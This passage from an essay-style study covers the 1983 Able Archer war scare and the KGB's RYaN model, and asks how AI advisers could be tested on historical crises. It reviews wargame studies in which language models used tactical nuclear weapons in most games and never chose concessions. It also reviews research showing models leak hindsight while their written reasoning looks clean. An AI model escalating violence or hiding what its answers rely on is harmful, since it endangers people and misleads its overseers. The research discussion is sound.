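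The score measured strength, not the chance of an attack. KGB analysts connected the two by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. The computer did not test that assumption against history. In October 1962 the United States had about nine times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, yet Kennedy chose a blockade rather than an attack. Even if the small Soviet arsenal had deterred him, that arsenal was much larger by the 1980s. The board estimated that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could still have delivered roughly 1,500 warheads, about a quarter of the 6,100 its war plans required.

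The weights were a problem too. In this invented example, the Soviet Union is strong militarily and weak in everything else:

| | Soviet strength (US = 100) | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 80 | 40% | 20% |
| Economy | 30 | 40% | 50% |
| Technology | 20 | 20% | 30% |
| **Overall score** | | **48** | **37** |

The second set of weights puts the score below the danger line, although nothing about either country has changed. Modellers usually prefer the weights that best predict past events, but the United States had never launched a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, so the KGB had no past attacks to test its weights against.

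The board suspected that a computer model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. But Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, noted that American computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet missiles, and thought his own government should be just as wary of Soviet systems.

The historian Simon Miles doubts that RYaN was ready for use in 1983. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he used archives from several Warsaw Pact countries and concluded that it was still a research project. About a month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" had yet to be taken. Officials didn't agree on the final list of 292 warning signs until 1986.

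The two accounts may describe different parts of the same programme. The KGB could have been running its model of relative strength since 1979 while it was still working out how to combine signs of an imminent attack. That would explain most of the disagreement between the accounts, but historians can't confirm it while the KGB's archives remain closed.

### How the warning signs fed the fear

In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. He gave a special KGB institute until November to work out what officers abroad should look for. Some officers believed the instructions were badly thought out because the deadline was so short.

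Many of the signs were sensible, such as troop alerts and changes to NATO's war plans. The KGB also wanted to hear about stranger ones, such as full car parks at the White House, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and movements of gold and rare paintings. A government expecting nuclear war might well stock up on blood, but blood banks hold drives in peacetime too, so a drive is useful evidence only if drives are more common than usual.

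From February 1983 Moscow required stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. The political officers working on RYaN in London did not believe that an attack was imminent, but they sent alarming material because headquarters wanted it. In March 1984 the London station sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable. Reports usually did not name their sources, so an analyst in Moscow could easily have mistaken the story for secret intelligence. Headquarters also praised London for reporting a local appeal for blood donors, one of the things it had told London to look for.

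The board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle". Worried leaders asked for more reports, and the reports made them more worried. The officers mostly left their doubts out of their reports, so those doubts didn't break the cycle.

This can badly distort an estimate. Suppose officers watch 292 independent signs, each with a 5% chance of looking suspicious in an ordinary fortnight and a 10% chance in the fortnight before an attack. Even in an ordinary fortnight, about 15 will look suspicious. Each is twice as likely to look suspicious before an attack, so an analyst who sees only those 15 will multiply the odds of an attack by 2¹⁵, or about 33,000.

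The other 277 signs looked normal, though, and each one slightly lowers the odds. With all 292 included, the odds should change by a factor of

2¹⁵ × (0.90 ÷ 0.95)²⁷⁷ ≈ 0.01

The full set of observations makes an attack about 100 times less likely, while the suspicious ones alone make it 33,000 times more likely. Moscow required reports even when there was nothing new, which could have supplied the 277 missing observations, but the KGB's London station often failed to send its fortnightly reports.

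### The exercise and the Soviet alert

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes the scenario. In it, a war starts in Yemen and spreads until Soviet forces have taken Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. Soviet troops then invade West Germany and use chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responds with nuclear strikes.

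In the 1983 exercise, NATO used new procedures and message formats, and its forces moved on paper from normal readiness through each stage of alert instead of starting at the highest stage, as in earlier years. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying dummy warheads.

Miles writes that the National Security Council kept President Reagan and other leaders out of the exercise to show Moscow that it was only a rehearsal. He cites a 1989 interview with Robert McFarlane, who had been Reagan's national security adviser. But McFarlane told the board around then that he couldn't remember hearing anything about Able Archer, which weakens this evidence.

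Leonard Perroots then headed intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe, at Ramstein in West Germany. On the morning of 5 November he read that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had been on heightened alert since the evening of 2 November. Perroots (1989) recalled in *End of Tour Report Addendum* that one squadron in each regiment had orders to arm its aircraft and be ready to take off within 30 minutes. If every regiment had the same orders, they covered at least 108 aircraft. One squadron had trouble balancing its planes and asked to leave off a jamming device. Perroots's analysts inferred that the squadron was loading weapons it had never loaded before, probably for war.

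Other information took longer to reach him:

| What happened on the Soviet side | When Perroots or his colleagues learned of it |
|---|---|
| Air units stopped their normal flights for about a week | Near the end of that week, because a weekend and a Soviet holiday had made the quiet look normal |
| Fully armed fighters stood on alert at a base in East Germany | About 9 November, from photographs |
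| An air army in Poland made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons" | December |
| KGB headquarters looked for evidence that NATO would attack under cover of the exercise | 1985, from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had spied for Britain |

On 5 November Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the Soviet activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should put more real forces on alert. Perroots advised watching carefully but said there wasn't enough evidence to justify an alert. The board later called his advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might really fear an attack.

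### Two advisers at Ramstein

Suppose Minter had also asked an AI adviser. The first adviser, like the Brookings machine for 1962, was trained on American doctrine, and it responds to a Soviet alert by recommending an American one. Because more than 100 armed aircraft could take off within half an hour, it recommends arming American aircraft too. This would protect them if the Soviet Union were about to attack, and it would do little harm if the Soviet alert were not a threat.

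The second adviser also considers how the exercise looks from Moscow, as Holmes and Wheeler would want. It can do this without Gordievsky's secrets. Warsaw Pact exercises routinely depicted a NATO attack launched from a large training manoeuvre, and the Soviet Union had itself used exercises as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. NATO was now simulating a rise through the stages of alert, and bases including Ramstein were practising how to prepare aircraft for combat. If American crews began preparing aircraft for real, Soviet observers could easily conclude that the exercise had been a trick.

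This adviser would have agreed with Perroots. It might also have suggested pausing the practice at Ramstein until the Soviet alert ended, which would have been safe whether Soviet leaders were frightened or planning an attack.

The difference between the two advisers comes down to one number. Let p be the chance that the Soviet alert is preparation for an attack, and b the share of the harm from that attack that an American alert would prevent. Let r be the chance that an American alert would frighten Moscow into starting a war that otherwise wouldn't happen. If the two wars would be equally bad, raising the alert is worthwhile only if

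p × b > (1 − p) × r

If p is 1 in 1,000 and an alert would prevent 10% of the harm (b = 0.1), raising the alert is a mistake when r is more than about 1 in 10,000. If p is 5%, the limit is about 1 in 190. An alert might also deter an attack, which would make b larger. If it deterred half of all planned attacks, b would be at least 0.5, and the limit for a p of 1 in 1,000 would rise to about 1 in 2,000. The first adviser ignores r, so it recommends an alert however frightened Moscow might be.

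The first adviser would have been more dangerous if it had known the hidden fact about nuclear preparations in Poland, because it would have recommended a bigger alert. The second adviser would also have had a harder decision, since the preparations could mean either that Moscow was about to attack or that it was terrified. Perroots admitted that he didn't know what he would have advised if he had seen the report of them in time. Gordievsky later reported that KGB analysts expected a real attack to begin from a NATO alert stage called State Orange. According to Perroots, American forces were simulating State Orange when Minter asked his question.

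According to the National Security Archive, two senior CIA officials replied to Perroots that without better warning from Washington, another officer might have recommended an alert with "serious escalatory consequences".

### How dangerous was it?

The main evidence that the Soviets were seriously alarmed is what their forces did. The board found that their response went well beyond their response to earlier Able Archers. They flew more than 36 intelligence flights and used helicopters to move nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, though it couldn't say how deeply. American intelligence saw no large-scale preparations for war.

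When Perroots's account came out in 2021, Kaplan (2021) wrote in Slate that the two countries had come closer to nuclear war than historians had realised. Jones and Hoffman, in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, reported that planes loaded with nuclear bombs had been on alert in East Germany. That goes further than Perroots, who described a probable war load there and nuclear preparations in Poland. An article in War on the Rocks objects that the detail about the jamming device doesn't prove that anyone loaded nuclear bombs.

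Miles argues that Soviet-bloc officials knew they were watching an exercise. East German officers had described the scenario accurately in advance and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. A spy for East Germany at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo's first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. Several senior Soviet officers later said nobody had expected an attack, and some men in missile bunkers remembered their alert as a precaution for the 7 November holiday.

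Miles also argues that the story of a near-war depends, directly or indirectly, on Gordievsky. That is a fair criticism of many books, but it doesn't apply to the air force alert. Perroots stressed that Gordievsky knew nothing about the alert, which American intelligence had detected separately.

The date the Warsaw Pact ended its alert bears on whether its commanders feared an attack. Miles says the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons. Frightened commanders would hardly have relaxed at that moment. But the board says only that the alert had apparently ended by 11 November, when the exercise was finishing. Sources also disagree about when Able Archer began. The board and Miles say 7 November, Perroots remembered 3 November, and a British report said 2 November. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal Survival, cites an American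 Air Force report against the 2 November date.

Some Soviet evidence supports the board. In February 1984 a confidential Soviet military journal said it had become hard to tell NATO's exercises from real preparations for an attack. Military writers had reasons to exaggerate the threat, just as retired generals had reasons to play it down when they spoke decades later.

Most likely, Soviet air commanders took the exercise seriously enough to arm their planes, but the political leadership never came close to ordering an attack. If so, the episode was less dangerous than Kaplan suggests, but Minter's question still matters. A real American alert would have reached those armed squadrons first, and nobody knows how their commanders or Moscow would have reacted.

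### Scoring a replay when historians disagree

Suppose researchers replay 5 November 1983 and ask two advisers how likely it is that Soviet leaders fear an attack. They grade the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what turned out to be true, so a lower score is better.

| Adviser's forecast | Score if Soviet leaders were afraid | Score if they were not |
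|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The first adviser wins if the board is right, and the second wins if Miles is right. More computing power can't settle whether the board or Miles is right, because they disagree about what happened.

The recommendation is easier to judge than the forecast. Perroots's advice not to raise the American alert looks sound on both accounts, because raising it could have been disastrous if the board was right and no threat called for it if Miles was. But researchers still couldn't say how badly the adviser that recommends matching alerts had failed, or how much credit the other deserved for warning about Moscow's fear.

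The board suggested that analysts handle this kind of uncertainty by rating each plausible explanation on how likely it is and how dangerous it would be to wrongly reject it. In 1984 analysts could reasonably have thought that Soviet talk of war was probably propaganda, but they should still have warned that if the fear was real, ignoring it could help start a war. Researchers wouldn't need to agree on what Soviet leaders believed to check whether an adviser gives this kind of warning.

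They would also need to agree on which documents to use. The National Security Archive reported in November 2025 that the State Department had removed 15 pages on Able Archer, including Perroots's account, from its official history. A replay built from the new edition would lack the best description of what Perroots knew when Minter asked for his advice.

### What RYaN can show about newer systems

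RYaN is good evidence of what can go wrong before any program starts calculating. The KGB's leaders had decided that an attack was likely, asked for signs of one, and praised the people who sent them. Modern software wouldn't do much better if it received reports of the 15 suspicious signs but not the 277 normal ones.

The episode is much weaker evidence about how well a modern system would reason. The public has one score from RYaN and no copy of the program, and nobody has traced a Soviet decision to it. A language model might also do things that RYaN apparently could not, such as recognising that an urgent cable repeated a story from a British newspaper, though it might not do so reliably.

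Researchers could test this by giving a system the London reports with and without their sources, then adding the fortnights when nothing happened, to see how its estimate of the risk of attack changes. They could also tell it at the start that its superiors expect a war. If that raises its estimate even though the evidence hasn't changed, the system has the same weakness as the London station.

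## Language models put into the crisis, and the problem of what they already know

The KGB's program had no data on how the autumn of 1983 would end, but a modern language model's training text includes memoirs, histories and school essays about all four crises. If a researcher tells a model that it is 16 October 1962 and asks what Kennedy should do, the model may work out that a blockade is best, or it may repeat what Kennedy did. The researcher can't tell which from the answer alone.

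### Thirteen days with two language models

*From Script to Stage*, a paper from December 2025, borrows its method from film-making. The researchers began with the request "I want to reproduce the Cuban Missile Crisis" and refined it as results came in. A "screenwriter" program turned the request into ten candidate plans for an experiment, and "director" programs criticised the plans and picked one. Another program then created two players, the United States and the Soviet Union, which acted in thirteen one-day steps. The researchers mainly used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-5 mini from 2025.

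The chosen plan lists 29 factors that might affect the outcome, such as each leader's hostility, and gives each a number. Some of the numbers are odd. In the setting meant to match history, American nuclear strength is 0.9 and Soviet strength is 0.85, although the United States had about nine times as many nuclear weapons.

The researchers compared the players' moves with ten events from the real crisis, from the creation of ExComm on 16 October to the secret deal on 28 October. A program that measures how close two sentences are in meaning rated the similarity at 53.5 out of 100, and GPT-5 mini rated it at 72.5. The simulated crisis ended in "peaceful resolution, but tense relations", which the researchers counted as a match.

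They then ran it again with a Kennedy who always took a hard line, and repeated the original crisis with simpler players.

| Version | Similarity, by sentence comparison | Similarity, by GPT-5 mini | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 53.5 | 72.5 | Peace with tension |
| Hard-line Kennedy | 50.9 | 66.3 | Limited fighting |
| Players without emotions or expert knowledge | Not given | 63.2 | Not given |
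| Players with only a name and a role | Not given | 42.1 | Not given |

In the hard-line version, American and Soviet forces start shooting at each other around 23 October, yet the similarity score drops by only 3 to 6 points. GPT-5 mini even rated that version as closer to history than the original crisis with simpler players. Since the score changes so little when two nuclear powers start fighting, it can't be much use for judging advice on how to avoid such fighting.

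The peaceful ending is weak evidence too. While the players act, a director program compares events with the planned storyline and injects a "correction event" whenever events drift from it. This steering will tend to make the simulation end the way October 1962 did, whatever the players are like.

Even without the steering, a model could score high for at least three reasons: it might remember the events, imitate a cautious president well, or reason well about the evidence. Only the last would help a leader in a new crisis. Researchers could tell these apart by changing a fact that ought to change the advice, such as how soon the missiles would be ready, and seeing whether the model's moves change. The hard-line experiment changed Kennedy's character instead, so it mostly shows that a model will act aggressively when told to.

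### An invented crisis with no ending to remember

A researcher can avoid the problem of memory by inventing the crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models from 2025 play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The powers are loosely American and Soviet, as of about 1958 to 1962. President Alpha is young, Harvard-educated and cautious after some early setbacks abroad. Premier Beta rose from humble origins and likes dramatic gestures. (Few readers will struggle to identify them.)

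Each turn, both models assess the situation, predict the rival's next move, announce an intended action, and then choose their actual one. They pick from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes push a nuclear move one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knows it wasn't deliberate.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the tournament's 21 games, and 76% of the games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear strikes, meaning attacks on the enemy's homeland.

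| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic strikes | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was, because both times it reached all-out war, an accident had escalated a slightly less extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up. In *Shall we play a game?*, a plain-language summary, Payne (2026) adds that the models showed little horror at the prospect of all-out nuclear war, even though the game had reminded them how devastating it would be.

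The tournament has no known ending for the models to recall, but it isn't a replay of a past crisis. It has no historical records or decision to examine, and the models command the forces themselves instead of advising a person who does.

Payne's study doesn't fully avoid the influence of history either. Payne considers the objection that the Cold War setting led the models to act out the Cold War. He answers that each model kept its own style whichever side it played, and that models copying the real Cold War would have stopped short of using nuclear weapons. This is a good answer to the concern that the models copied the events, but they may have copied the period's strategists instead of its leaders. Payne suggests that they might treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable because a lot of Cold War writing did.

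The rules matter at least as much. Each turn, territory shifts towards whichever side took the more escalatory action, and the bigger the difference, the bigger the shift. A side that gains enough territory wins. A side that concedes therefore loses territory unless its opponent concedes just as much in the same turn, and the two sides can't negotiate a trade first. Kennedy's offer to remove the missiles from Turkey would have been a poor move in this game. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but the rules still reward escalation in a way that a real crisis may not.

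### The model or the game?

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, September 2026) describes a wargame that at first produced no nuclear attacks. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. The models set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. They held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red some tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again found ways to avoid war, this time without the demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and that game ended in nuclear use.

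League and Dawson were responding partly to an essay by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame the escalation on training text that contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson propose that it comes from the objectives in the game. They say they can't yet tell which explanation is right, because they ran each version only a few times and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways.

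The small number of runs is a problem. If a version of the game leads to nuclear use 30% of the time, the chance of seeing none in three runs is 0.7³, or about 34%. The contrast between the second game and the third is suggestive, but a few dozen runs of each would be much more convincing.

Payne's results support both explanations. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so the framing of a game can greatly change a model's behaviour. But in the same scenario about a threatened alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns. The rules were identical, so that difference must come mostly from the models, and perhaps partly from luck.

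Researchers could separate the causes by changing one feature at a time. Two kinds of goal (imposed or self-chosen), two ways of moving (menu or free text) and three models make 12 combinations, or 600 games at 50 games each. Running that many games is affordable with language models but never was with human players.

In a replay of 1962, the wording of the president's goal could therefore decide the advice. Kennedy began the crisis certain that the missiles had to go. A model given their removal as a fixed objective is in the same position as Red in the third game.

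### Telling a model to forget

The easiest way to try to keep hindsight out of a replay is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In January 2026, *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues) tested this on nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers took 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The answers to 201 became known before any of the models' training data ended, so every model had probably seen them. The answers to the other 276 became known after all the training data ended. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before 1 January 2023, a date before any of the answers were known. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both sets.

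Without the instruction, the models' Brier scores averaged about 0.11 on the old questions and 0.24 on the new ones (lower is better). The instruction closed 48% of that gap.

A forecaster who always gave the right answer the same probability would score 0.24 by giving it about 51%, hardly better than a coin toss, and 0.11 by giving it about 67%. With half the gap left, the probability would be about 59%. The instruction made the models worse at "predicting" what they had already seen, but still better than they were at predicting what they hadn't.

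Li and colleagues used human forecasters' scores to check whether the old questions were easier. People scored 0.232 on the old questions and 0.243 on the new ones, almost no difference (lower is better). The researchers also compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data runs to about the end of that year, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data runs to September, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen, so memory is the most likely explanation for the gap.

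The instruction worked worst on politics and geopolitics questions, where it closed only a third of the gap, compared with 91% on business questions. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. If so, the Cuban missile crisis is close to the worst case, because people have been writing about it for more than sixty years.

#### Reasoning that looks clean

Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal its hindsight. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the reasoning for mentions of anything after the cutoff, and human checkers agreed with it on 94% of a sample of 36. GPT-4o found no such mentions in 98.8% of the answers from models trained to reason at length. Yet these models kept a larger advantage on the old questions than ordinary models did, 0.097 against 0.067.

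In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It wrote that ceasefires within a year are historically rare, and suggested 10–20% as a starting point. The reasoning mentions nothing from after the cutoff, and it may be the real basis for the forecast, since a careful person could have said 4% too. No single answer can show whether the model was remembering what happened. The leak of later knowledge appears only in the average over many questions.

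This makes checking a memo's sources, as De Waal did for the memo on Iran, a less reliable test of any crisis replay. A memo to Kennedy might correctly cite only documents from October 1962 and still reach its conclusion because the model has learned how the crisis ended. Checking the sources can show that the evidence dates from the time, but not that the model reached its judgement without hindsight.

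#### Better instructions

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (June 2026), Asai, Lin and colleagues tried two ways to make the instruction stronger. In the first, the model states its cutoff date before it answers. In the second, it briefly lists relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. They tested both methods on GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, from 2024, and gpt-oss-120b, from 2025.

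One test used 900 historical events from the thirteenth century onwards. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 a cutoff date no later than the year of the event and asked whether the event had ever occurred, so the correct answer was no. A plain instruction produced that answer 72% of the time, and a combination of two methods produced it 89.5% of the time.

That is a big improvement, but a crisis memo depends on many facts. If a memo involves ten later events and the model has an independent 0.895 probability of suppressing each one, the chance that it suppresses all ten is about 33% (0.895¹⁰).

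The plain instruction also worked less well when the cutoff was close to the event. It succeeded 75% of the time with a cutoff nine years before the event and 67% with a cutoff in the same year. This matters for a crisis replay, which needs a cutoff days or hours before the outcome. The combined method didn't have this weakness and succeeded about 91% of the time with a same-year cutoff.

A harder test used questions about the consequences of later events without naming those events. This is closer to giving advice, because the answer to whether bombing Cuba would lead to war depends on things the question doesn't mention.

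| Model | Plain instruction | Told to think step by step | Both new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 25% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 | 39% | 33% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 61% | 70% |

GPT-4o succeeded half as often when it reasoned step by step. Asai and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff, which then affect the answer. That would be a problem for crisis advice, because a president would presumably want the model to think as carefully as possible. Even the best method failed at least 30% of the time.

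### How a question can reveal its answer

Hindsight can enter a replay even if the model remembers nothing about the crisis. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller can already check the prediction, the answer must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040.

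They also give a more realistic example. In 2021, someone could sensibly have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a researcher uses that question to test a model in 2025, and the model can tell what year it is, it can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and a yes could not yet be known.

The existence of a crisis replay is evidence about how the crisis ended. A model that recognises a replay can infer that someone survived to write it, that the government papers survived, and that civilisation is in good enough shape to build language models. It can therefore lower its estimate of the probability of a general nuclear war in 1962 without recalling any facts about Cuba.

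The choice of question can also reveal what happened later. Paleka and colleagues found that questions written afterwards from news reports are often too specific, because reporters write about things that happened. One question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit, which nobody would ask beforehand. Similarly, someone who has read Dobbs might ask, "Could the bunker at Bejucal hold nuclear warheads?", but an analyst in October 1962 had thousands of photographs and no particular reason to choose the one of that bunker.

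Search tools cause a similar problem. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, and got prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began. Even if the pages were old, their ranking reflected what became important later. An archive of the missile crisis has the same bias if historians digitised only the papers that turned out to matter. An adviser given only those papers is spared most of the work of deciding which information is important.

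A model's official cutoff date is not entirely reliable either. GPT-4o's was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. It might have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend treating a model's release date as the only firm limit on what it knows.

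That suggests one fairly safe kind of replay, using a crisis that happened after the model came out. De Waal's memo on Iran may have come close to this, if Claude's training data ended before the attack. But governments usually keep their secret papers closed for decades, and by the time they open them, every new model will have been trained on accounts of how the crisis ended. A government could run the replay itself, with its secret papers, soon after the crisis.

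### Models with old training text

For the crises of 1962, 1973 and 1983, the alternative is a date-bounded model, trained only on text from before a chosen date so that it has no later knowledge to suppress.

| Model | Size, in parameters | Training text ends |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Several versions, from 1913 to 1946 |
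| StoriesLM | 110 million | Many versions, from 1900 to 1963 |

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on about 54 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), nearly all from old books in Harvard's libraries. Developers usually teach a model to answer questions by showing it answers from people or other models, which brings in modern ideas. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues used only answers made from the words of the old books.

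Two tests checked whether knowledge of events after the models' cutoffs had leaked into them. The first measured how improbable descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 were under each model. For TypewriterLM and Talkie, descriptions of events after their cutoffs were more improbable, while a modern model showed no such rise. In the second test, the models were asked directly about 1,744 events, and an answer counted as correct only if it gave the right year and some real information.

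| Model | Correct on events before its cutoff | Correct on events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie (conversational version) | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM (best version) | 6.2% | 0.1% |

A model that can recall only 6% of the events it should know about could have many leaks that this test would miss, even though the results in the right-hand column look excellent. Talkie's result is stronger evidence because Talkie recalls far more. But it could still identify the American president of 1936, six years after its cutoff.

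Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that had started before 1913 and continued after it. The catalogue dated these publications by their first volume, so the later volumes got through.

Removing every later date wouldn't solve this. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained small Polish models on text up to 1918 and found genuine old documents that mention future dates, such as a 1908 loan with repayments until 1968. Scanning errors also turned the year 1289 into 1989. A filter for 1962 would have similar trouble with Soviet economic plans and American budgets for 1965.

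#### Nothing suitable for the four crises

The closest match for October 1962 is StoriesLM, which has versions with cutoffs up to 1963. But it is about a hundred times smaller than Talkie and belongs to an older type of model that mainly analyses text, so it couldn't write a memo to Kennedy. Researchers would also need a version with a cutoff before 1963, because the 1963 version's training data might include newspaper reports about how the crisis ended.

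Even less is available for the 1973 and 1983 crises. Luo and colleagues and Kocur both survey earlier date-bounded models, and neither mentions one with a cutoff between 1963 and 1999. This is probably partly because most books and newspapers from those decades are still under copyright.

The larger models with earlier cutoffs aren't good enough to advise anyone yet. On difficult school science questions, most with four choices, TypewriterLM got 27.9% right and Talkie got 35.6%. Guessing would get about 25%, and a modern model with only 4 billion parameters got 51.6%. TypewriterLM can also take in only 8,192 tokens at a time, roughly 6,000 words, which a few intelligence reports would fill.

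Models trained only on older text would also lack the background needed to understand the crisis. Text up to 1930 contains nothing about nuclear weapons, and text up to 1946 would cover Hiroshima but not long-range missiles, NATO or Castro. Researchers would have to explain all of this in the question, and their explanations would reintroduce hindsight.

### A clean replay, step by step

A clean replay of 20 October 1962, when Kennedy's advisers split between an air strike and a blockade, might go like this.

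1. **Write the marking scheme first.** Before running anything, the researchers decide what sound advice would include. A good memo might work out what the 90% estimate for the air strike meant, mention that nobody had located the nuclear warheads, and admit that the risk of escalation was a guess. The scheme should give no marks for choosing the blockade as such.

2. **Train a model on text that ends before the crisis.** The end of 1961 is safer than October 1962, because the researchers can supply the newspapers of 1962 separately. They then test the finished system for leaks, by asking about 1963 and later. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, who used Talkie to study how people imagine the past, stress that the boundary must hold for the whole system. A clean model with a modern search engine or modern instructions is no longer clean.

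3. **Supply the secret record, with arrival times.** The model should get each document only once it had reached Washington, and should get the dull and mistaken ones too, including the 200 or so false reports of missiles from before 1962. In a separate run, it could also have the reports that were still sitting unread in an office. If it needs a search tool, one that simply matches words is safer than one that ranks documents by modern ideas of importance.

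4. **Ask an open question.** "What should the president do next, and what does he most need to find out?" gives away very little. "Should he choose an air strike or a blockade?" rules out diplomacy before the model has started.

5. **Disguise the crisis for modern models.** The researchers will probably want to test a powerful modern model as well. They can change the names, places and dates, then ask another copy of the model which crisis it is looking at. If it says Cuba, the disguise has failed. A good disguise is difficult, because there are not many stories about missiles on an island near a superpower. It also removes useful knowledge, so the documents have to describe how the invented Soviet leader behaved in earlier crises.

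6. **Add decoys with other endings.** In one decoy, the photographs show ordinary air-defence missiles. In another, the rival leader has already ordered an attack, and a blockade would only give him time. The researchers can also use real cases that turned out differently, such as the Egyptian build-ups before October 1973 that came to nothing. The decoys need to look as authentic as the real file, or the model may learn to tell them apart by their style.

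7. **Run it many times.** Language models give different answers to the same question. If a model recommends a blockade in 60% of 10 runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. With 100 runs the range narrows to about 50–70%, and with 1,000 to about 57–63%. The researchers should also vary the wording of the question and the order of the documents.

The decoys are the most informative part. Suppose the model recommends a blockade in 90% of runs with the real file, and in 88% of runs with the decoy where a blockade would be a mistake. Its advice then hardly depends on the evidence, so the 90% isn't a sign of good judgment. If it recommended a blockade in only 20% of the decoy runs, it would at least be responding to what was in the file.

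Date-bounded models are hard to compare with modern ones. If a date-bounded model recommends the air strike and a modern one recommends the blockade, the modern model might be using hindsight, or it might just be more capable. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available pair of models differs only in the cutoff date.

Researchers could train two models of the same size on the same amount of text, with the same proportions of books and newspapers. One model's text would end in 1961, while the other's would include text from later decades in place of some older material. They would then give both models the same file from 20 October 1962. Any consistent difference in the models' advice would give a rough estimate of how much hindsight had affected it.

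## What a few survived crises can and cannot prove

Even a replay that excludes all hindsight covers only one crisis. Researchers can't show that an AI adviser would have made October 1962 safer without also working out what would have happened after it gave its advice. They would need far more crises than have occurred to show that such advisers are reliable.

### Adding a machine to ExComm

*Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) proposed six tests for a sound counterfactual. The right-hand column applies them to the claim that the missile crisis would have been safer if ExComm had had an AI adviser.

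| Test | What it asks for | How the AI adviser does |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Say exactly what changes and what follows from it. | Poorly, until someone specifies the machine, the question and what "safer" means. |
| Logical consistency | The assumptions must fit with each other and with the change. | Poorly, if 1962 has the chips for AI but the same cameras and missiles. |
| Historical consistency | Alter as few known facts as possible. | It depends on how the machine gets into the room. |
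| Theoretical consistency | Rely on well-established theory. | Poorly, because experts disagree about what moved Khrushchev. |
| Statistical consistency | Rely on well-established statistics. | There are none on leaders who took AI advice in a nuclear crisis. |
| Projectability | The reasoning must make predictions that researchers can check elsewhere. | Quite well, if the claim is narrow enough. |

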